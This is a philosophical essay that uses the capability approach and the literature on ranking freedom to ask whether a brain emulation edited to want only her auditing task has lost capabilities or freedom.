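# The capability approach and the worker edited to want only her task

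## The edited worker and the terms of the capability approach

The capability approach is a way of judging how well a person's life is going by what she is really able to do and be, not only by how happy she is or how much she owns. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built an influential theory of justice on it. People mostly use it to think about poverty, disability and the position of women, but it can also be applied to the edited worker, a computer copy of a human mind altered so that she does one job gladly and wants nothing else. Her life is hard to judge because she may have lost opportunities that she will never wish to use.

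### An emulation and three edits

A brain emulation is a computer model that works the way a particular brain works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

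The edited worker is an emulation of a whole human brain. The case assumes that she has the complete personality of the person she copies, handles unforeseen situations and keeps learning for years, which would earn her the top marks on the scales Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade the behaviour of such models. It also assumes that she thinks and feels as that person would. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey, so it doesn't support this assumption, and anyone who rejects the assumption will think there is nobody whose life could go well or badly.

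No worker like her exists. Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress in brain emulation only in small animals such as worms and fruit flies, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Nobody has uploaded even a fly, as the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a response to viral videos of "virtual flies".

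Suppose a firm runs an emulation of a skilled auditor. She checks company accounts for a living, plays the cello on Sundays and rings her sister most evenings. The firm's engineers then edit the emulation so that she checks accounts all day, enjoys the work and wants nothing else, including rest, company or another job. Firms that compete on labour costs might have a motive to order such edits. Nobody mistreats the edited auditor, and if a visitor asks how she is, she truthfully answers that she has never been happier.

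The engineers could produce this worker in different ways, and the verdict on her may depend on which one they used. This report uses three labels to distinguish them, none of which is an established term.

A *wants edit* removes every want except the want to do the task, and leaves skills and reasoning unchanged. After the edit, the auditor still remembers the fingering of her cello pieces and could explain why people ring their sisters, but she never feels inclined to play the cello or ring her sister.

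A *powers edit* removes the abilities she doesn't need for the task. She can no longer read music, or follow a conversation once it strays from accounts. On its own this edit would be cruel, since she might go on missing her sister while being unable to talk to her.

A *judgement edit* removes the worker's ability to question or revise her aims. She can still work out the quickest way through a set of accounts, but she can no longer ask whether checking accounts deserves her whole life. If a friend argued that it did not, she could follow each step of the argument without taking it as a reason to change. A judgement edit alone would leave the cello, the sister and whatever else she wanted that day in place, but she could never reconsider any of it.

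Only the wants edit, then, can produce the contented worker by itself. A real edit could combine all three, perhaps without anyone intending it. Brains grow and prune connections, and Zanichelli and colleagues put a model that does the same at the emulation end of their scale. An auditor who never again wants to play may therefore lose the skill through disuse, so a wants edit could slowly turn into a powers edit.

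### Equality of what?

The approach grew out of an argument about equality. Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) is the text of a lecture he gave at Stanford University on 22 May of that year. In *Freer than others*, a London Review of Books review of one of Sen's later books, Bernard Williams explained that the title's question matters because every modern political philosophy favours equality of something. Even libertarians, who would let people keep whatever they gain without force or fraud, think that everyone has an equal right to exert herself in the market and not to pay tax on the proceeds. Being for or against equality therefore settles little until one says which feature of people's lives to compare.

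The same choice of measure arises when one person is compared with herself at an earlier date. *Core Ideas and the Framework* (Robeyns 2017) allows for this use of the capability approach, though most evaluators compare different people. The case of the edited worker calls for this use, since it compares her before and after the edit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sets out why Sen rejected two popular measures of how well off people are. One measure is resources. If two people have the same income but one uses a wheelchair, comparing their incomes misses two of her disadvantages. She has less money left after paying for the wheelchair, and she can do less with it because she can go only where a wheelchair can go.

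The other candidate is happiness, which economists call "utility". A utilitarian could answer the wheelchair case by giving the disabled woman more money until she is as happy as her neighbour. But if she takes great pleasure in small things and the neighbour is very hard to please, the same rule gives the extra money to the neighbour. Sen thought it plainly wrong to give someone less help because she is easier to satisfy. He also worried, from the study of real poverty, that people in lasting deprivation often learn to be content with it.

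Measured by resources, the auditor is no better or worse off after the edit if the firm pays her the same wage and gives her the same computing power as before. Measured by happiness, she is much better off. A planner who wanted to maximise total happiness would have good reason to order the same edit for all her colleagues, while one who wanted to equalise happiness would take resources away from her, since she needs so little to be content. Both could make these decisions without finding out what she is still able to do.

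### Functionings, capabilities and what turns one thing into another

Sen's alternative rests on two terms. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The capability approach*, the current Stanford encyclopedia entry, define capabilities as the doings and beings that people can achieve if they choose, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. Their examples are being well-nourished, being educated, travelling and getting married. Travelling is a functioning, and the real opportunity to travel is the matching capability. Whether a person has that opportunity does not depend on whether she ever leaves home.

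A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, of which she lives one. It contains combinations because options that are open singly may not be open together. Robeyns gives the example of a poor single parent in a country with few social services, who can either hold a job that feeds the children or stay at home and give them proper care, but cannot do both. Counting the options one by one would overstate what this parent can do. The number of options is also a poor measure because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes, the chance to buy a tenth brand of washing powder hardly compares with the chance to vote.

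A smaller capability set need not be a worse one either. Robeyns stresses that "functioning" and "capability" are neutral words. Depression is a functioning in her sense, and so is membership of a criminal gang, and a society can give men a real capability to rape. If the engineers had removed only the auditor's tendency to despair, she would have fewer functionings open to her but no grounds for complaint. Not every writer uses the terms this way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only valuable functionings. This makes little difference in the auditor's case, because music and a sister's company are valuable on anyone's account. But anyone who objects to an edit has to say what was lost and why it was worth having.

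The best-known illustration of why Sen wanted both terms compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Their bodies may be in exactly the same state, but the first could eat and has chosen not to, while the second has no food. Someone who looked only at functionings would judge them equally well off, which seems a serious mistake. The edited auditor might have an unedited colleague who loves accounts so much that she has dropped everything else and works every waking hour. The two would spend their time in the same way. The colleague is like the person who fasts, because she could take up an instrument tomorrow. It is harder to say whether the edited auditor resembles her colleague or the starving person, and on the evidence so far one could argue it either way.

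Sen means *real* freedom here, as opposed to formal freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with voting. A woman may have the legal right to vote but be unable to because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Another may live next door to a polling station in a country that bars women from voting, or where she risks injury if she tries. Neither woman has the capability to vote. Suppose that the firm's contract gives the auditor her evenings off and lets her resign at a month's notice. These are formal freedoms, and they survive any edit because they depend on what the firm permits. After a powers edit, at least, her free evenings are about as much use to her as the distant polling station is to the woman who can't get there.

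In these examples, the obstacles between the right and the opportunity are distance, law or threats, which all lie outside the woman. The approach's wider notion of *conversion factors* also covers features of the person herself. Conversion factors are the features of a person, a society or a place that determine how much functioning someone gets out of a given resource. The standard example is a bicycle, which people value for the mobility it gives them. A healthy adult who learned to ride as a child gets a lot of mobility from it, while someone who never learned or who has a physical impairment gets little. Robeyns calls such features personal conversion factors. Customs that keep women off bicycles are a social conversion factor, and bad roads are an environmental one. The factors also interact. Being unable to walk restricts a person far less in a city with ramps, accessible buses and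 passengers who routinely help.

Editing acts on the personal factors, most clearly in the powers edit. With a cello and a free evening, the auditor could make music before the edit but not after it. The wants edit is harder to place. Robeyns's examples of personal factors are metabolism, physical condition, sex, reading skills and intelligence, which are all facts about a body or an ability, and a want is neither. One could stretch the category to include wants, since a person with no inclination to play gets no music out of a cello, but then an ordinary person who dislikes the cello would also have a defective conversion factor, which sounds wrong.

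Social and environmental factors could also ruin an emulation's life without any editing. A firm might switch the auditor on only during working hours, or run her in surroundings that contain nobody to talk to. Her capability set would then be tiny even though her mind was intact. Anyone assessing what an edit has taken from her has to hold these conditions fixed, or they will attribute to the edit losses caused by her schedule or surroundings.

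Applying all of this to an emulation is an inference. Robeyns writes of functionings as belonging to a human being who is "an embodied being, not merely a mind or a soul", and being well-nourished does not readily apply to someone who does not eat. But the emulated worker may well have a body of some kind, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe embodiment, in which a brain model receives sensory input from a simulated or robotic body and moves it, as one way to test an emulation. Robeyns also separates universal functionings from the forms they take in a particular society. For example, being safely sheltered is universal, but owning a house is not. For an emulation, safe shelter might mean secure hardware that nobody can switch off on a whim. Work, play, learning and friendship apply to her with little change.

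### One framework, many theories

So far these are only terms of measurement, and no verdict on the auditor follows from them. Robeyns sharply distinguishes the single capability approach, a general and deliberately unfinished framework, from the many capability theories, which fill it in for some purpose, such as measuring poverty, reforming a school curriculum or saying what justice requires. In her view, many complaints that the approach is vague or silent on some matter are misdirected, because the theories are meant to supply those details.

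The framework has a fixed core. Anyone who uses it has to evaluate lives by functionings, capabilities or both, take conversion factors into account and accept that more than one kind of functioning matters. The last requirement rules out judging the auditor's life by her happiness alone. Being happy is a functioning, and a theorist could in principle declare it the only one that counts. Robeyns concedes that such a theory would be consistent but says it would make no sense, because the approach was developed as an alternative to measuring lives by happiness. The core also includes Nussbaum's principle that each person is an end, and never simply a supporter of the ends of others. The firm's profits and its clients' well-kept books therefore cannot make up for a loss to the auditor in an evaluation of how her own life goes.

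Beyond the core, Sen and Nussbaum differ. Sen fixes no list of the functionings that matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a philosopher's list would pre-empt the values people may come to have, and he leaves the choice to public reasoning and democratic procedure among the people concerned. He can still rank some options when those people disagree. Four people might value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four will still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy, because each values a unit of health more than a unit of literacy.

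The same reasoning applies to the auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit adds one unit to her happiness and takes one unit each from her friendships and her play. Whether people must call the result a gain or a loss depends on whether they think the unit of happiness is worth more or less than the other two together. Sen's method gives a verdict without any list only if everyone taking part in the discussion agrees on this. Who takes part is also an awkward question. The people concerned should decide, but if many of them are edited workers, those workers will all vote for the task.

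Nussbaum avoids that trouble by committing herself to a list in advance. She argues from human dignity that every constitution should guarantee everyone a minimum threshold of ten central capabilities, including play and affiliation. Play and the company of other people stay on the list whether or not the auditor cares for them. Nussbaum therefore owes a defence of each item to someone who sincerely has no use for it, and the edited worker is an especially clear example of such a person. The list also leaves open whether the auditor has the capabilities on it. She would fall below the threshold for play only if she were unable to play, not if she were merely indifferent to it.

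The edited worker has few functionings beyond working and being happy, though she is as happy as the engineers could make her. A capability theorist cannot conclude that she is well off because she is happy, since happiness is only one functioning among several. If capabilities are what count, the theorist also cannot conclude that she is badly off merely because her functionings are few. The colleague who gave up everything for accounts has just as few, but chose them from a wide set. Robeyns thinks people can reasonably disagree over whether to judge by functionings, capabilities or a mixture, and the choice makes a large difference to how the auditor is judged.

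Sen imagined a woman without legs who, by some quirk, finds her bicycle delightful. She still lacks transport, and despite her delight she might appreciate transport if she could really have it. That second point is much of why we think she is missing something. It also applies to the contented poor, many of whom would presumably welcome a better life if they could have one. It does not apply to the auditor after a wants edit. Capabilities are what people can achieve if they choose to, and she will never choose to play the cello. Even with a free evening and her technique intact, she will hand the cello back and ask for more accounts to audit.

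## How editing changes the options open to a person

Whether playing the cello is still one of the auditor's options depends on how we separate what a person can do from what she chooses to do. Sen expressed that distinction mathematically in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Editing a person's wants and editing her powers change different parts of his model.

### Sen's model

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set the model out step by step. It starts from the commodities a person has, written x. A function c converts commodities into characteristics, which are the same whoever holds them. A loaf contains so many calories, and a cello can produce certain sounds. Another function, f, converts characteristics into functionings, and each f stands for one way of using what one has. Someone with a loaf might eat it, or share it with a neighbour and so keep up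 a friendship. The result is b, the list of what she ends up doing and being:

b = f(c(x))

The person chooses f, but only from F, the ways of using things that are feasible for her. F differs between people. A trained cellist's F includes ways of getting music out of a cello, while a beginner's includes only ways of getting noise out of it. She may also have some choice of commodities, for instance because she can spend her wages on different things, and X stands for all the bundles she can get. Her capability set, Q, contains every b that she could reach with some available x and some feasible f:

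Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

Q shrinks if X or F shrinks. A powers edit shrinks F. The engineers leave the auditor her cello and her hours of computing, but they delete every f that would turn these into music or conversation. If the firm runs her for fewer hours, it shrinks X. A wants edit changes which f she picks but leaves X and F as they were, so b changes while Q stays the same. Conversion factors help to determine F, and wants determine the choice from it, so the wants edit has a clear place here that it lacked among the conversion factors. A judgement edit also leaves Q unchanged, since it only fixes the aims by which she already chooses.

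Sen cares about b as well as Q. The Understanding Society blog post *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes his view that how well a person is depends on the kind of life she is living. He turns b into a single measure of well-being with a "valuation function", which gives each possible list of functionings a number. The number it gives the auditor after a wants edit would again depend on how much weight it puts on happiness. Basu and López-Calva think an evaluator needs to know both the set a person could choose from and what she chose.

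All of this assumes that being able to do something doesn't depend on wanting to do it. The usual definition of capability, as what a person could achieve if she chose to, makes the same assumption. If the auditor chose to play after her wants were edited, she would play well.

*Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune 2018) gives some reason to doubt Sen's assumption. Brune divides capability into an ability inside the person and an opportunity outside her, either of which can be present without the other. His skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum has the ability to build a good house but only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal to build with. The auditor on short hours likewise has an ability without the opportunity to use it, and after a powers edit she has the reverse problem. But Brune also observes that feelings and dispositions can inhibit abilities. The complete absence of an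 inclination might inhibit one too, in which case a wants edit would shrink F after all. Whether ability requires the power to want is a hard question, so we first consider what follows if Sen's assumption holds.

### Four cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm runs the auditor for twelve hours a day. A day's accounts take her eight hours, playing takes two and company takes two. She does each in full or not at all, and does nothing in any spare hours. All three activities fit in the twelve hours, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible days. Before any edit, she chooses the day with all three.

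If an edit changes only what the worker wants, she has the same hours and skills, so all eight possible days are still open to her. She checks accounts for eight hours and idles for four. If an edit instead removes her ability to play and to spend time with others, only two of those days are left, the day with the task and the empty day.

The remaining case begins with the wants edit. The firm notices that the edited auditor idles for four hours a day, so it stops paying for them and runs her for only eight. Play and company still fit into eight hours, together or singly, but the task now fills the whole day. She loses the three days that combined the task with play, company or both, and five remain. She doesn't mind, because she never used the hours she lost.

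| Case | Days open | Day she chooses | Best open day by the edited ranking | Best open day by the unedited ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 12 hours | 8 | Task, play and company | Task alone | Task, play and company |
| Wants edit, 12 hours | 8 | Task alone | Task alone | Task, play and company |
| Powers edit, 12 hours | 2 | Task alone | Task alone | Task alone |
| Wants edit, 8 hours | 5 | Task alone | Task alone | Task alone, or play and company |

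In the last three cases she does the same thing, so an evaluator who looked only at how she spends her day could not tell them apart. But the sets of days open to her differ. Both days left by the powers edit are among the five left by the short hours, and those five are among the original eight. Ranking the sets by freedom therefore requires only the assumption that taking options away never makes a person freer. The harder question is whether she loses anything that matters when the set gets smaller.

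More capability would not make the edited auditor more satisfied, although economists often assume that the two are linked. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Carmen Herrero in which a planner distributes goods to raise the capability of whoever has least. Herrero shows that an efficient distribution of capability is also efficient at satisfying people, but she assumes that more capability always brings a person more utility. Giving the auditor her four hours back would raise her options from five to eight without raising her utility, so a planner concerned only with satisfaction would give the hours to somebody else.

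### Counting the options

The simplest way to measure a set is to count what is in it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three innocent-looking axioms leave no alternative. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them in a survey of the field:

- *Anonymity*: any two sets that contain a single option each offer the same freedom.
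- *Monotonicity*: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: if the same new option joins two sets, the comparison between them stays the same, and it also stays the same if an option they share is removed from both.

The proof starts with four options, a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} and {b} tie. Adding c to both gives {a, c} and {b, c}, which tie by independence. In the same way, {b, c} ties with {b, d}, so any two pairs tie. By monotonicity, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that sets of the same size always tie and that a bigger set always ranks above a smaller one.

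By this rule, the auditor loses none of her eight options through the wants edit, three when the firm then shortens her hours, and six through the powers edit. These figures are less exact than they look, because they depend on how finely her options are described. If play could mean either cello or chess, and she has time for only one of them, the original set contains twelve days, the short-hours set seven and the powers-edit set still two, although nothing about her life has changed.

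Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive" principle. Their anonymity axiom implies that a worker who can only check accounts is as free as one who can only spend the day with friends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Sen's in which the quality of people's options improves in a way that counting misses. Wiping out malaria in a region increases the capability of the people who live there, though it adds no option to their lives and removes the "option" of living among malarial mosquitoes.

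Foster tests how much the result depends on each axiom. He weakens monotonicity, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, and he drops the part of independence about removing options. The rules that satisfy the remaining axioms all count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. If the ceiling is five, the powers edit reduces the auditor's freedom but the shorter hours do not. If it is two, she has equal freedom in all four cases. The axioms don't determine where the ceiling should be, and Foster concludes that the original theorem depends mostly on anonymity.

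Sen attacked both anonymity and monotonicity, but according to Gekker, most later writers kept monotonicity in some modified form. He finds the axiom reasonable for measuring how much choice a set offers, but less so for measuring how a particular person values the set. The distinction is useful for the auditor, who has more choice in twelve hours than in eight, though it makes no difference to her.

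### Valuing a set by its best option

Economists have traditionally ranked sets of options by the best option in each. Which option is best depends on how the options themselves are ranked, and the edited auditor's options could be ranked by her current preferences or by the ones she had before the edit.

In the edited ranking, a day of the task alone comes first, perhaps tied with a day that also includes some music. Either way, all four sets contain the day of the task alone, so by this ranking they tie, and the firm has taken nothing from her through the powers edit or the shorter hours.

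The full day comes first in the unedited ranking. The powers edit and the shorter hours both remove it from her options, so both count as losses. The wants edit alone does not, because it leaves her options unchanged, including the full day, and the same options offer the same freedom under any ranking. Calling the wants edit alone a loss by the unedited ranking requires comparing the days she actually lives, the full day before the edit and the task alone after it, which is a judgement about her functionings.

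Philosophers have discussed this problem in the case of ordinary people whose preferences change under pressure. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, imagines Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we rank his options by his old preferences, the ban made him less free, because it removed his best option. If we rank them by his new preferences, he is as free as before, since he can still become a farmer. Most political philosophers think the second answer must be wrong, and that Bob cannot undo the effect of the ban by getting used to it.

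### Berlin's objection

Isaiah Berlin had met the same difficulty in his own definition of liberty. In the original 1958 version of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he defined political liberty as the area within which a man can do what he wants. He later corrected this, in a passage quoted in a Mises Institute essay, writing that if freedom depended on satisfying desires, one could increase it "as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them", and could make people free by conditioning them. In the 1969 wording quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, he no longer mentions wants and asks in what area people are left to do what they are *able* to do.

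A wants edit is conditioning of the most thorough kind, and the auditor's case illustrates Berlin's worry. Suppose the engineers perform the powers edit first. The auditor misses her sister and her music, and by her own ranking the best day left to her is far worse than the one she had. A week later they perform the wants edit. She regains no abilities and the firm adds no hours, but the better of her two remaining days is now the best day she can think of. If the measure follows her current ranking, the second edit restores all the freedom that the first one took.

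If a person is free when she can do what she wants, the firm could free a frustrated worker either by letting her play or by stopping her from wanting to, and the second would be cheaper. I can't see how anyone who measures freedom this way could accept that result.

Defenders of the best-option rule could reply that the unedited ranking should apply throughout. The wants edit then leaves the measure unchanged, so Berlin's argument doesn't apply, and the loss from the powers edit still counts. But they would need a reason to judge someone by a ranking she has given up. A woman who longed at twenty to be a concert cellist, and at forty no longer cares, is not less free at forty because orchestras have stopped hiring. If the auditor's old ranking has more authority than this woman's old ranking, that must be because of how the auditor lost hers.

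The fixed version also ignores every option except the best. Suppose the firm made the unedited auditor work, play and ring her sister on a strict timetable, with no alternative. Her best option would still be available, so by this rule she would be as free as before. Berlin would disagree. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) describes his dispute with Hobbes in terms of doors. For Hobbes a person is free if the door she prefers is open, while for Berlin every door must be open, including the ones she has no wish to go through. The article argues that there should also be no powerful doorkeeper who could close them. By that standard the auditor was unfree before anyone edited her, since the firm could always switch her off.

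Another possible reply is that the rule was meant to measure only how well a person can expect to satisfy her preferences, not how free she is. Berlin's argument then does not apply, because removing desires does leave fewer of them unsatisfied. But this reply makes the rule similar to the happiness measure that Sen rejected.

A few people deny that the result is absurd. Costella mentions the view that Stoics and Buddhists free themselves by giving up desires, to which most writers on freedom reply that calling this freedom may hide oppression. Even someone who admires the Stoic can see that the auditor's case is different, because the firm's engineers removed her desires. So Berlin's objection defeats the best-option rule as a measure of freedom when the rule uses her edited ranking. With her unedited ranking, the rule survives his argument about desires but fails his test of the doors.

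### Counting what a reasonable person might prefer

A compromise is to count only the options that a reasonable person might prefer. Jones and Sugden (1982) were early proponents of this idea in *Evaluating choice*, and Pattanaik and Xu later took it up. Costella gives a rule by Puppe and Xu that can put it into practice. To compare two sets, one pools them, marks the options that matter and counts the marked options in each set.

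Suppose that reasonable people could put any of three days first: the full day, a day of the task alone (as the devoted colleague chooses) or a free day of play and company. The auditor has all three options before the edit and after an edit to her wants. With short hours she has two, because the full day is no longer available. After an edit to her powers she has one. Counting only the options that a reasonable person could put first avoids the worst oddities of counting, since describing play more finely adds nothing unless a reasonable person could put the new options first. This rule also answers Berlin's objection, provided that editing her doesn't change what counts as reasonable.

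That proviso is hard to guarantee. Costella distinguishes several ways writers have defined a reasonable preference. Some use an objective standard, which means somebody must defend the claim that play is worth preferring whatever the auditor thinks. Others use the preferences she might hold in future. If the edit is permanent, she will only ever have one ranking, so the only option that counts is the task alone, and all four cases tie. Still others use the preferences of her social group, or of a sufficient share of society. These would protect a single edited worker among ordinary people, but not a workforce of edited auditors, whose group has no other preferences to appeal to.

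Constanze Binder's alternative, which Costella also describes, starts from the person's own values and identities. One option ranks above another only if she ranks it no lower under any of her identities, and every complete ranking consistent with this counts as reasonable. The unedited auditor is an accountant, a musician and a sister, and she ranks her options differently under each identity, so she has several reasonable rankings. If the wants edit removes her identities as a musician and a sister along with the wants, only her ranking as an accountant remains.

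Foster shows that the rules are closely related. If one admits a single ranking, comparing sets by the admitted rankings is the same as the best-option rule. If one admits every possible ranking, counting the options that matter becomes counting all of them. The rules therefore differ largely in whose wants they admit, and the edit interferes with that choice.

Foster also asks why the options a person doesn't choose would have any value if her preferences were fixed and everyone could predict her choice. The philosopher Richard Arneson has claimed that unused capabilities are pointless. One answer is that people often don't yet know what they will want, so extra options are useful to them. Kenneth Arrow turned this into a measure by giving each possible set of preferences a probability and averaging the value of the best option under each.

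Suppose the unedited auditor is equally likely each morning to want the full day, the task alone or the free day, and that getting the day she wants is worth 1 and any other day 0. The original eight options are then worth 1 to her, the five left by short hours are worth 2/3, and the two left by the powers edit are worth 1/3. After a wants edit she always wants the task alone, so all three sets are worth 1. The powers edit would have reduced the value of her options by two-thirds before the wants edit, but now it does not reduce it at all. Berlin's problem returns because the probabilities describe her own wants, which the engineers control.

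Costella tries to avoid appealing to reasonable preferences at all. She argues that options matter partly because a person expresses herself by rejecting them. An unchosen option contributes to this self-expression if the person can compare it with her best option, isn't indifferent between the two, and doesn't find it worse by every one of her cares. Medicine meets these conditions for Bob even after he has come to prefer farming, because some of his cares still favour it, though he now gives them less weight. Medicine therefore still matters to him as an option, and the ban still reduces his freedom.

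The edited auditor has no care left that favours an evening of music, so she finds it either worse in every respect or a matter of indifference. In both cases it doesn't count as an option open to her. Costella recognises this limit and gives the example of a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every one of her cares, because society has shaped the cares themselves. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation, treats it as a separate problem and does not claim to solve it. Editing the auditor to want only her task is an extreme form of it.

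### Why choosing matters in itself

Under the rules considered so far, unchosen options matter because of their number, their quality or their use in an uncertain future. Sen thinks choosing can also be valuable in itself. He suggests describing functionings in a "refined" way that takes account of the alternatives. Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, quotes his remark that fasting "is choosing to starve when one does have other options", which makes it a different functioning from starving. Similarly, checking accounts all day when one could have played differs from checking accounts all day because one can do nothing else. In this respect, the auditor's life after a powers edit is worse than her devoted colleague's.

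Sen and Foster developed the point in 1997 by treating the ability to choose as a functioning. Basu and López-Calva note that this functioning is odd because it depends on all the others. It has no numerical level of its own, and a person can't usually choose how much of it to have. They represent it by the set from which she may choose. On this description, the colleague has the set of eight days and chooses the task alone. After a wants edit that leaves her twelve hours intact, the auditor has the same set and makes the same choice. The refined description still doesn't distinguish the two, so anyone who thinks the colleague has something the auditor lacks has to look beyond the set and the choice.

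Sen distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom (the options a person has) from its process aspect (how she comes to choose). Foster illustrates the process aspect with Jill, a graduate who has become a teacher. Society might have removed engineering from her options because it thought the job unsuitable for women. Pressure from a local chieftain might have distorted her preferences, or an official might have made the choice for her. Foster thinks any of these would affect how we judge the outcome, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway. An edit to a worker's powers resembles the removal of engineering. An edit to her wants resembles the chieftain's pressure but is far more effective.

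Sen thinks that process matters alongside capability, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of life expectancy. Women generally live longer than men, for largely biological reasons, so someone who cared only about equal capability for a long life would favour men in health care. Sen rejects this as unfair to women. A capability theorist could likewise agree that the wants edit leaves the auditor's capability set unchanged and still object to it as a way of treating her.

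But an objection to the process concerns what the firm did, and it may not show that the auditor now has less than her colleague. If she does have less, it is probably because her colleague could decide tomorrow to take up the cello and she could not. Sen's model gives both of them the same eight days because it counts a day as open to anyone who would live it if she chose to, whether or not she could make that choice.

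## Whether someone who cannot want a thing is able to do it

Capability is usually defined as what a person would achieve if she chose to. This definition leaves open whether someone who can't choose to do something is capable of it.

Whether the auditor can still play music depends largely on how thoroughly the engineers edit her wants. If they only delete her fondness for music, it could grow back, as interests do in people who have neglected them for years. She would then be someone who doesn't want to play at the moment, and nobody thinks that makes a person unable to play. But a firm that has paid for a permanent worker would presumably also ask the engineers to prevent the want from ever forming again, so suppose it did.

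### If she chose to

Philosophers call this kind of definition a conditional analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a standard version, in which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly described liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will", and thought that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. By Hume's standard, editing the auditor's wants takes away none of her liberty, because she still does whatever she wills.

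The analysis gives the right answer for most of the things people can and can't do. Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and it prevents him from choosing one. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but he concludes that he is utterly unable to touch the sweets. *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) adds a case of Susan Wolf's, in which a woman attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but is too paralysed by fear even to consider it.

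These examples are also a problem for the definition of capability. Suppose a woman lives next door to a polling station but has a phobia that stops her from ever choosing to leave the house. She would vote if she chose to, so by the definition she has the capability to vote, but few people would agree that she does.

It is less clear that the auditor resembles her. The phobia, the aversion in Lehrer's example and the terror in Wolf's all get in the way of something the person might otherwise do. The auditor has no such obstacle to playing music. She has no reason to play, and would if she had one. Suppose a client who loves Bach refuses to hand over his ledgers until she plays him a sarabande. She wants the ledgers, so she plays, and plays well. Lehrer's aversion, if it really makes the person unable to touch the sweets, would stop him whatever he was offered.

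Defenders of the conditional analysis have tried to repair it in several ways. Donald Davidson thought the problem was the word "try", because trying is itself something a person may be unable to do. He proposed instead that a person can do something if she would do it whenever she had desires and beliefs that gave her reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't help with Lehrer's case, since Lehrer can't have the relevant desire. It helps even less with the auditor, because the engineers removed the desires she would need.

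A later group of philosophers compares abilities to the dispositions of objects. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging won't break when someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. Likewise, a person might keep an ability even when something stops her from using it, as the auditor seems to have kept her musicianship. Clarke objects that this comparison leaves out what people usually care about. If something prevents a person from acting, and she has no say over whether it is there, it isn't up to her whether she uses her capacity. Clarke had in mind obstacles that would make an attempt fail, whereas the wants edit prevents the attempt, but it still isn't up to the auditor whether she ever plays for pleasure again.

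Kearl and Wallace argue that even the best recent conditional accounts of ability face counterexamples and assume the ability to perform basic actions, which is part of what the accounts were supposed to explain. So capability theorists who define capability with the words "if she so chooses" rely on an account of ability that many philosophers reject.

Distinguishing general from specific ability does not settle whether the edited auditor can still play the cello. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the *general* ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a racket and ball, she also has the *specific* ability, because every prerequisite for serving is in place. Capability is closer to specific ability, since it includes the opportunity. After the edit to her wants, the auditor has a cello, a free evening and her old technique, but whether she has the specific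 ability to play depends on whether wanting to play is also a prerequisite.

### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability, and wants should either have a place in this scheme or be left out for a reason. A *basic capability* is the innate equipment from which a person can develop more advanced capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newborn, who has the equipment for speech but can't yet talk. (Sen uses the same phrase for the freedom to do the few things people need to do to survive and escape poverty.) An *internal capability* is what a person develops from this equipment through training and nurture. A *combined capability* is an internal capability together with the outside conditions for using it. The ten items on Nussbaum's list are combined capabilities.

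The auditor was born with a good ear and steady hands, and lessons made her a musician. With a cello and a free evening, she had the combined capability to make music. Less free time takes away only the outside conditions, while a powers edit takes away her musicianship. The edit might spare her good ear, and the firm could then point out that she is free to take lessons again.

Tengland (2019), in *Health and capabilities*, distinguishes being able to read from being able to learn to read, and argues that for health, only the first kind of ability is enough. People need to be healthy already, not just able to become healthy if they wished. If the same holds for music, the auditor loses the capability when she loses the skill, even if she could easily relearn it.

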